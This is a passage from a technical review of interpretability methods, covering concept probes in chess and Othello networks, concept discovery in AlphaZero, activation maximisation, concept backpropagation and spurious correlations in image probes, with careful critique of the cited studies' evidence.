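This is good evidence that the concepts are related to how AlphaZero plays, but it is still correlation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. They did not change the activations to test this, partly because chess concepts are hard to separate. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may produce activations unlike any the network has encountered, which could make its later computations meaningless.

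### The same probes on an open network

Other researchers could not check these results because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues wrote that sharing its code and weights was technically infeasible, and training a comparable network takes enormous computing power. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, got that power from volunteers, who generated the self-play games on their own computers. It has published finished networks and checkpoints, including a family with AlphaZero's design.

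Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on 12 of these checkpoints. They used nine data sets, eight for yes-or-no concepts and one with random labels. The networks first developed a strong representation of check, and soon afterwards one of threats to either queen. Concepts involving pawns were represented most strongly in the earlier layers.

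For all eight concepts, Hammersborg and Strümke found results strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. They judged the similarity from plots, and the two programs' checkpoints do not correspond exactly. They also left out Stockfish's scores, so they did not test whether the r² of 0.75 replicates. Still, the replication makes it unlikely that the main pattern is unique to one company's network. The open weights also allow others to try new methods, as Hammersborg and Strümke did with a type of saliency map they call an information-importance map.

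### "Black or white" and "mine or yours" in Othello

A concept can seem missing from a network because the researcher has defined it in the wrong terms. The best-known example comes from Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour.

Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. It never received a picture of the board or the rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They trained probes to determine whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 26% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's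 best layer. These results suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were about 99% accurate in the later layers.

Both sets of labels describe the same board, but they differ in a way that matters to a linear probe. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If a black disc counts as 1 and a white disc as −1, then

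colour = m × t

The probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. This is the same problem as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, where no straight line could separate the tigers and zebras from the other animals. The more complex probes succeeded because a hidden layer can compute the product.

Describing discs as "mine" and "yours" is useful to the Othello network because it predicts moves for both players, and this description makes the rule for a legal move the same for each. AlphaZero's designers built this perspective into its input, which always shows the board from the side of the player to move. McGrath and colleagues defined their chess concepts from that side too.

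Nanda and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT uses the direction. They changed the activations along it to switch the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from about 2.7 to about 0.1. Li and colleagues had achieved a similar reduction with their nonlinear probes, but they had to adjust the activations step by step until the probe's output changed, whereas with the right concept, adding a vector was enough. These interventions are much stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the network uses the direction, because its predicted moves changed as the rules of Othello require.

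### Concepts without human labels

All these probes look for concepts that somebody thought of in advance. A program that plays better than any person may also have concepts that nobody has named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's search in place of human labels. From a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept might explain the preference, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

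v·h⁺ₜ ≥ v·h⁻ₜ

at every step t, where h⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and h⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a weaker one. If the preferred line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which again makes most of them zero. (A working version also has to exclude the vector with only zeros, which satisfies every inequality.)

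An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the optimisation method on concepts with known labels. On new examples at layer 19, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's scores. Moving activations towards the vectors for strategic themes helped AlphaZero's network solve puzzles on those themes, and the vectors that had done best on new examples helped most. The network's moves therefore depend partly on these directions, which McGrath and colleagues could not show with probes.

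To find unfamiliar concepts, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to the resulting vectors.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each vector, the researchers collected existing positions in which the preferred line satisfied the inequalities, rather than creating new positions to make the vector respond strongly, as concept maximisation would. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's moves on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on these positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

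The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in a hundred passed both filters. "Novel" here means that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, so a grandmaster might still know it.

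### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

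| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One grandmaster seemed to learn the concept of provoking a weakness before carrying out a plan. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, and in one continuation White can then give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson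 and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and the results don't support a much stronger claim. Scores improved for eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and ten coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which would be highly significant with their reported standard error of 0.12. But the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the evidence considerably weaker.

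The new puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues divided them at random and each player saw only a few. The players may also have learned to look for less natural moves. The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters did not, so the study cannot distinguish learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

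The concepts are also hard to describe. For the bishop puzzle and others from the same vector, Schut and colleagues suggest a mixture of improving one's pieces, restricting the opponent and exploiting weaknesses, but they admit that the common element may not be clear. Because these concepts have no names, researchers can't check whether a vector matches what people mean by a word, as they can with a human concept. The evidence that a vector represents a single idea comes mainly from how well students do on new examples.

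### Unfamiliar starting positions

McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on new positions from the same archive of ordinary chess games as the training positions. A probe might therefore rely on familiar arrangements of pieces that tend to accompany a concept. Chess960 offers a way to test this, because it keeps the rules for moving pieces but shuffles the back row at the start, so memorised openings don't help.

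For *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, and had strong players label them. The concepts included control of the centre, open lines and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The researchers probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that chooses moves without search. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at nearly amateur level.

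They trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on both kinds. These are the results for their logistic regression, a standard linear probe:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9% | 63.3% |
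| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Sparse vectors, found with a method adapted from Schut and colleagues, were more accurate on both kinds of position but lost about as much, 8 points on average. Losses across all the methods ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 points, so the abstract's figure of 10–20% overstates most of them.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts, but the results seem to support a weaker claim. Accuracy fell for every concept, so part of what the probes detected was specific to ordinary chess. The linear probes still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so some of it carried over. The drop in accuracy may also come from the probe and not the network, since a probe trained only on ordinary positions can pick up on patterns that the network does not depend on.

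Training new probes on Chess960 positions could in principle settle this. When Lomasov and colleagues tried it, the new logistic regression probes performed even worse on all six concepts than the probes trained on ordinary chess. They suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the model to interpret. A simpler explanation is that 240 positions are very few for a probe with 1,024 inputs. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 for each concept.

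They also found that accuracy fell with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, which they interpret as a drift from human-like to "alien" representations. But they report no probe on the raw board, so the high early scores may partly reflect patterns already easy to read from the input. Accuracy could also fall in late layers because the network has finished using a concept and moved on to choosing a move, which is one of the explanations McGrath and colleagues gave for the same decline in AlphaZero.

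## Concept maximisation, or changing an input until a probe responds

Concept maximisation changes an input a little at a time until a trained probe responds strongly, while the trained network and the probe stay frozen. Looking at what has changed can help identify which features of the input raise the probe's output, which can't be determined from the probe's accuracy. For example, a probe for a threatened queen might respond to the attacking piece, or to an arrangement of pawns that often accompanies such attacks.

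### Activation maximisation

Concept maximisation comes from activation maximisation, an older method for studying single neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces that method to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain angle. They had to guess which pictures to try. With an artificial network, a researcher can compute how each pixel affects a neuron and adjust the picture accordingly.

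Training a network uses the same computation to adjust the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for picture x, each step is

x_new = x + ε∇a(x)

where ε sets the size of the step. The search usually starts from random noise and stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of steps. To maximise a concept direction v, the researcher replaces a(x) with v·h(x), where h(x) is the activation of a whole layer.

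Without further constraints, the search rarely produces a recognisable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks like coloured noise to a person. A search that starts from a photograph can end with a picture that looks almost the same but gets a different label, such as a school bus labelled "ostrich". *Feature Visualization* (2017) attributes part of the noise to the operations that shrink a picture between layers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

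Researchers have tried many ways to suppress the noise. Some methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the picture before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger constraint is to adjust the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. The generator is a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and in the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the list has 4,096 numbers. The pictures look much better, but it is harder to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

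A single picture can also show too little. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the search had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, and the main thing they shared was the texture of fur.

Kim and colleagues maximised their concept vectors in this way and obtained patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, which they took as confirming that the vectors represent those concepts. Nicolson and colleagues did the same for successive layers of a ResNet-50. Their car vectors produced box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones, which fits their view that vectors from different layers represent different components of a concept.

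In both cases the viewers knew which concept to look for, which makes a concept easier to see in a picture. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions also often produce pictures that seem meaningful, although less often than single neurons do. A recognisable picture is therefore weak evidence that a vector is right. The pictures are more useful when they contain something unexpected. For example, *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found road and vegetation in the picture for a car probe.

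### Concept backpropagation

A picture grown from noise does not show how a particular input would have to change to gain a concept. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, therefore start from a real input and look for a small change that gives the probe a chosen output. They search for the change s* that minimises

λ₁|P(L(s ⊙ s*)) − o| + λ₂ dist(s, s*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

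- s is the original input, such as a picture or a chess position, and s* is the change.
- ⊙ is the operation that applies the change to the input. For a row of numbers, it is ordinary addition.
- L gives the activation at the chosen layer, and P gives the probe's output for that activation.
- o is the output the researcher wants, such as 1 for "concept present".
- dist measures how far the changed input is from the original.
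- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the search gives to reaching the target and to staying close to the original.

The probe is the same sparse type McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero. At each step, the software computes the probe's output, then works backwards through the probe and the layers below it to find how each part of the input affects that output. Both ⊙ and dist must allow this calculation, so Hammersborg and Strümke choose them separately for each type of input.

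Because the target o is a number, the researcher can ask for a little more of a concept, or for less. The search doesn't use the layers after L, so a successful result shows what the probe responds to, but it can't show whether the network uses the concept to compute its output.

For a yes-or-no concept, P ends in a sigmoid, which can stall the search because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from the boundary. At a logit of −10, its slope is about 0.00005, so an input that the probe very confidently classifies as lacking the concept gives the search almost no gradient to follow. Setting a target for the logit instead of the probability avoids this. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports that maximising a classifier's logits gave better pictures than maximising its probabilities.

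### Entanglement in a network with two inputs

Suppose a layer has one neuron, with the activation h = x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the concept is "x₁ is greater than 1.5". In all the examples used to train the probe, x₂ happened to be 0. The activation therefore equalled x₁, so a probe with the logit 2h − 3 classified every example correctly.

At the starting input (0.5, 0), h is 0.5 and the logit is −2, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.12. To reach a target logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88, h must rise by 2 to 2.5.

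Raising x₁ alone would take a change of 2. The smallest change in straight-line distance follows the gradient of h, which is (1, 0.5). A move of t times this gradient raises h by t(1² + 0.5²) = 1.25t, so t has to be 1.6 and the change is

s* = (1.6, 0.8)

Its length is about 1.79, less than 2. Maximisation changed the second input even though the concept was defined on the first alone, which shows an entanglement that the probe's perfect accuracy did not reveal. The entanglement also causes errors on inputs such as (0.5, 2.5), where h is 1.75 and the logit is 0.5, so the probe detects the concept even though x₁ is far below 1.5.

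No other probe on this layer could avoid the problem, because the network has merged the two inputs into one number. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a different probe might well separate them. So an unexpected change can come from the network or from the particular probe. To find out which, a researcher can repeat the search with probes trained on different examples.

The example also shows how much the weights matter. Each unit of distance along the gradient raises the logit by about 2.24. If λ₁ is 1, the best solution goes all the way to the target when λ₂ is below 2.24 and leaves the input unchanged when λ₂ is above 2.24. The switch is less abrupt in a real network, where the response is curved, but the choice of weights still partly determines what the researcher sees.

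### Housing data

Hammersborg and Strümke first applied the method to a small network trained on Californian housing data. Each row of the data describes a group of homes by six features. Their concept was the average number of bedrooms divided by the average number of people in a household, and they set both weights to 1. These are the changes the search made to five groups, leaving out the age of the houses, which barely moved:

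| Group | Income | Rooms | Bedrooms | Population | Household size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 | +8.999 | +1.560 | +0.121 | −0.223 |
| 2 | 0.000 | +5.067 | +0.811 | +0.126 | −1.216 |
| 3 | 0.000 | +1.797 | +1.803 | −0.567 | −5.696 |
| 4 | +0.013 | −0.003 | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.798 |
| 5 | +1.125 | −0.007 | +0.001 | −0.061 | −17.494 |

Household size fell in every group, and the number of bedrooms rose or stayed the same. As long as household size remained positive, the real ratio went up each time, so the probe had learned something closely related to it.

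But in the first two groups, the total number of rooms rose about six times as much as the number of bedrooms. The ratio doesn't include total rooms, but homes with more bedrooms usually have more rooms. Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that the network may be better understood as handling rooms, bedrooms and household size together. From an accurate probe alone, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the network represents the ratio separately.

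The side effects depend heavily on the starting point. Total rooms hardly changed in the last two groups, while income rose in the fifth for no obvious reason. A researcher who maximised only the fourth group would have concluded that the probe responds almost only to household size.

It is hard to judge whether the altered groups are realistic, because Hammersborg and Strümke do not say whether the table is in the normalised units they used for training, and they list the changes without the starting values. A fall of 17.5 people per household, for example, is possible only if the group started with more than that.

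### Handwritten digits and clothes

When Hammersborg and Strümke changed the pixels of a picture directly, they ran into the problem familiar from activation maximisation. The search satisfied the probe by adding faint noise all over the picture. They solved this with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder D that rebuilds the picture from the list. The search adds its change to the list:

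s ⊙ s* = D(E(s) + s*)

dist(s, s*) = ‖D(E(s) + s*) − s‖₂

The double bars denote the straight-line distance between the pixels of the rebuilt picture and those of the original. The search is now limited to pictures the decoder can produce. Some of the differences between the maximised picture and the original may come from the autoencoder, which rebuilds pictures imperfectly even when s* is zero. A fair comparison would therefore use the rebuilt original.

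One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the concept "loopiness", meaning whether people usually draw the digit with a closed loop. An autoencoder was both the network under study and the tool for changing the images, and the probe took its compressed representation as input. The search succeeded on all the digits tried, but many of the resulting images looked very different from the originals.

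The labels make these results hard to interpret. Hammersborg and Strümke labelled 0, 6, 8 and 9 as loopy and all other digits as not loopy, whatever the individual drawing looked like. A probe could do well on these labels by detecting loops or by recognising those four digits. If a 7 turns into a 9, either explanation fits. A 2 that gained a small loop and remained a 2 would be more informative.

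For the other experiment they used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The concept was lightness, which they measured by comparing the number of bright pixels with the number that were not black. Here they probed an intermediate layer of an ordinary classifier and used a separate autoencoder to change the pictures. The search again succeeded on all the samples.

Hammersborg and Strümke also ran the maximisation on the same picture with λ₂ set to 0.1, 0.75 and 5, and the results differed greatly. They see this partly as an advantage, since the method needs little enough compute to do many runs and compare them. But they give no rule for choosing among the results, and a researcher could easily pick the one that matches their expectations.

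### Chess positions

The last application was chess on a six-by-six board. The network came from Hammersborg and Strümke's earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). It learned by playing 200,000 games against itself. The small board made this training feasible for researchers without DeepMind's computing power. Hammersborg and Strümke had probed the network for several concepts, including whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, using half a million labelled positions for each concept.

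A chess position cannot change by a small amount, because a piece is either on a square or it isn't. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore split the change into two sets of yes-or-no choices: s⁻ marks the pieces to remove, and s⁺ marks the pieces to add and the squares to put them on. The formulas become

s ⊙ s* = (s − s⁻) + s⁺

dist(s, s*) = c(s ⊙ s*) + ‖s⁺‖₁ + ‖s⁻‖₁

The last two terms count the added and removed pieces. The function c is a second neural network, trained to tell legal positions from illegal ones, and its output is low when a position looks legal. It is a network rather than a set of rules because the search requires a gradient. However, a search that can make a probe respond to meaningless noise might also find illegal positions for which c gives a low output.

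The aim was to maximise the threat to a queen. The queen belongs to the player to move in the paper's description of the experiment, but to the opponent in the caption to the results, as in the 2022 study. Three of the four positions shown ended with a successful threat. Failures were more common than with the other types of input, but Hammersborg and Strümke give no success rate for any of the four applications.

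Even successful positions often contained changes with no apparent connection to the queen. In one, the search removed a white rook and a black knight that seemed irrelevant. This might mean that the probe relies on strange patterns, but Hammersborg and Strümke strongly suspect that the search was at fault because the input is discrete.

In the two-input example, suppose x₁ and x₂ can change only by whole numbers. Rounding the earlier solution of (1.6, 0.8) gives (2, 1), which overshoots the target and changes x₂ unnecessarily. The best whole-number solution is (2, 0), which reaches the target exactly. But it leaves x₂ unchanged, so it doesn't reveal the entanglement the search was meant to find. With discrete inputs, we therefore can't tell whether there is entanglement just from whether the search changes an irrelevant input.

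Chess positions, unlike photographs, can be checked by the short program that labelled them, which could test whether the queen in a maximised position is really under attack. The researcher could then report how often the search satisfied the probe and how often it produced the concept. A large gap between the two rates would be direct evidence that the probe had learned something other than the concept. The housing ratio allows the same check. Hammersborg and Strümke report neither rate.

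### How much synthetic images help people

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate the features that cause a response from those that only happen to appear alongside them. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a viewer cannot tell whether the bird or the branch caused the response. If it was the bird, a picture made only to excite the neuron should contain a bird and no branch. Several experiments have tested whether people learn more from such pictures than from ordinary photographs.

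In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people synthetic pictures or photographs that strongly excite one part of a network, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. People were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident after seeing photographs.

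That test may favour photographs, because the new pictures were photographs too. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to the claimed advantage. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. For example, if the photograph shows a bird on a branch, someone who knows that the unit responds to the bird should choose the copy in which the branch is covered.

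Most of the participants were recruits from an online platform, and each saw only one type of reference picture:

| Reference pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67–68% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

Synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Participants could have scored 63% without any reference pictures by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they sometimes covered the important area badly. This probably lowered all the scores, but it doesn't explain why synthetic pictures had no advantage over photographs.

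*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared GoogLeNet's activations for photographs with its activations for synthetic pictures made to maximise its output for each class. Similarity was scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Against photographs of the same class, the synthetic pictures scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. A picture can therefore produce the right output through intermediate activations unlike those that photographs produce.

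They also proved a limit that better pictures cannot remove. For neural networks in general, knowing exactly which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, does not guarantee that someone can predict the value for a new input better than by guessing the midpoint. It does not even guarantee that they can tell whether the new value is closer to the highest or the lowest.

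Two very simple functions illustrate the proof. Let x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and compare

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g are both highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), and they have the same values at those points, so activation maximisation produces the same picture for both. But for the input (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and the experiments with people show that the pictures carry some information in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

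Concept backpropagation avoids part of this problem because it penalises distance from a real input. Starting from (0, 0), the smallest change that raises f by a small amount adds nine times as much to x₁ as to x₂, and for g the ratio is reversed. The direction of the change therefore distinguishes f from g, which their maximum cannot do. But it describes the probe only near that starting point, and the five housing groups show how much the result can vary from group to group.

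None of the experiments with people tested this kind of before-and-after comparison. They used images generated from noise and studied single units instead of concept probes. A viewer who sees both versions of a digit may learn more than one who sees only a synthetic image. A researcher could easily adapt the similarity check by comparing the activations of maximised inputs with those of real inputs that have the concept, layer by layer.

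### Using maximisation to check a direction

Activation maximisation can also test a direction without anyone interpreting a picture. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) distinguish between two directions for each concept. A probe uses the decoding direction to read how strongly the concept is present. Activations move along the encoding direction when there is more of the concept. The two can differ because a good decoding direction also has to cancel out whatever else affects the activations.

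They learned pairs of these directions without concept labels, and checked them as follows:

1. Collect pictures in which the decoding direction detects the concept.
2. Change each picture step by step to raise the decoding direction's response in the areas where it found the concept.
3. Record the activations in those areas after every step.
4. Fit a straight line to the recorded activations, and compare its direction with the learned encoding direction.

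If a probe and an encoding direction are correctly paired, changing the image to increase the probe's output should move the activations along that direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested 448 pairs in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 1,120 in EfficientNet, another image network. In about 90% of the pairs, the encoding direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the fitted line.

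A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Leaving out the step that selects which activations to learn from made the agreement visibly worse, so the test can tell better estimates from worse ones. It does not test whether the direction has the right name. A pair labelled "skyscraper" that responded to blue sky instead could pass, since more sky in the picture would move the activations along the sky direction.

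### Larger image models

Hammersborg and Strümke tested only small networks and left state-of-the-art image classifiers and large language models to future work. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that standard activation maximisation on modern networks produces images full of repeated fragments, and that these images become harder to interpret as the models grow.

Their own method records how strongly each channel of several layers responds to a set of real reference pictures. It then adjusts a synthetic picture until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than seeking the highest activation. A picture with twenty dog noses would not match, because it produces far more strong "nose" activations than a photograph of a dog. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its contribution to the neuron under study, which keeps grass,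 for instance, out of the picture for a bird's beak.

Görgün and colleagues tested this on five networks, including ResNet-50 and two large vision transformers. Their pictures were easier to understand than those from earlier methods, according to both a user study and several automatic measures, but scenes with complicated spatial arrangements remained difficult. They also adapted the method to directions that combine many neurons, so it could in principle work with concept vectors.

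The reference pictures are a problem, however, when the method is used to check a concept probe. If the probe was trained on the same pictures, and every striped object in them was photographed outdoors, a method that imitates them will tend to produce images with both stripes and daylight. Weighting by contribution should help, since it removes features that don't affect the probe's output, but much of a realistic picture's content can still come from the reference set. *Feature Visualization* notes more generally that the more realistic constraints make a picture, the greater the risk that it contains misleading correlations.

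### Language models and the problem of discrete inputs

Text has the same difficulty as chess on a much larger scale. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector. A search can adjust these vectors smoothly until a probe responds, but the resulting vectors will usually lie between those of real tokens and so correspond to no text. Moving each vector to the nearest real token can undo the effect or add unnecessary changes, like the rounding in the two-input example.

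The alternative is to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million possible single replacements and almost 500 billion ways to replace two tokens at once. The gradient can help identify promising replacements, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The search therefore has to run the model on each candidate to measure its actual effect.

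Distance is also harder to define for text than in the chess experiment, where counting the changed pieces was a reasonable measure. Counting changed words works less well, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can change every word while preserving it. The search would also need something like the legality classifier to keep the text readable. A language model's own estimate of how probable a sentence is could be used for this, but some of the wording would then reflect what is common in text rather than what the probe responds to.

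Hammersborg and Strümke's chess results give reason for caution, because their search failed in some positions and made irrelevant changes in others, even with only 36 squares and a few types of piece.

### Computing cost

Applying a probe takes one forward pass through the network. Each step of a maximisation takes a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient. During training, the two together take about as much compute as three forward passes, so a 200-step search on one input would take the equivalent of about 600. The total can be closer to 400 because the weights are frozen and the software can skip their gradients, and it can be lower still if the probe is on an early layer. An autoencoder or a legality classifier adds to the compute required.

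Hammersborg and Strümke say their method takes relatively little computation but do not report the number of steps or the time. Görgün and colleagues report that, on large image models, their method takes about 40 seconds to make a picture for an output class and two to three minutes for a neuron inside the network. Of two older methods, MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds and DeepInversion takes one to three minutes. At 40 seconds each, a thousand pictures would take about 11 hours, which is practical for studying a set of probes but far too slow for checking every input a deployed system receives.

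Searching through text would take more computation. If each of 200 steps also had to test 100 candidate replacements, the total would rise from 600 forward passes to more than 20,000 for one sentence.

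## Image probes that score well without learning their concept

A car probe can score well by detecting roads, because most photographs of cars include a road. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found road and vegetation in their maximised picture for "car". They also measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from things that accompany a concept. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including buildings, dogs and cars. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on 200 new pictures.

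### Probes that never saw the concept

For the concept "horse", their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as having one. These are its false positives.
3. Train a second probe to separate the false positives from the original 50 pictures without horses.
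4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contain horses.

The second probe's training images contain no horses, so it can learn only features that also occur without horses, such as pasture. Yet over all 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Guessing gives 50%, so they beat chance by 24 points, compared with 31 for the ordinary probes.

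The two vectors for a concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations with features that help predict a concept but are not necessary for it.

The accuracies support this conclusion better than the similarity does. The false positives all score high along the ordinary probe's direction, because that is how they were selected. A second probe that separates them from other pictures will therefore tend to recover that direction, whatever it represents, so part of the 0.62 similarity comes from the procedure itself. The shared features also may not be background. The dog probe's false positives suggested that it responded to animals in general, which are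 closer to the concept of a dog than lawns are.

### Why every probe was perfect in training

All 148 ordinary probes classified all their training pictures correctly. At the layer they used, a standard-size picture produces about 100,000 numbers, and the probe has one weight for each. Requiring w·h + b to equal 1 for every picture with the object and −1 for every picture without it gives 100 equations with about 100,000 unknowns. Such equations almost always have a solution, whatever the labels are.

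They have infinitely many solutions, and the training pictures cannot determine which one is right. In logistic regression with no penalty on large weights, the weights can also grow without limit once they separate the two groups, because doubling w and b makes every correct prediction more confident. Only the direction of the weights is then meaningful.

The direction then depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time, approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, produced a very different distribution of weights.

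### Weights that cancel noise

A classifier's direction can differ from the concept's even with unlimited examples. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because training finds the weights that best separate examples with the concept from those without it, and these can include weights on neurons that the concept doesn't affect.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Everything else in the pictures also affects the neurons. We can treat this as noise that has a variance of 1 in each neuron and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept's effect. If the noise is normally distributed and the same in both groups, the best classifier weights are

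w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

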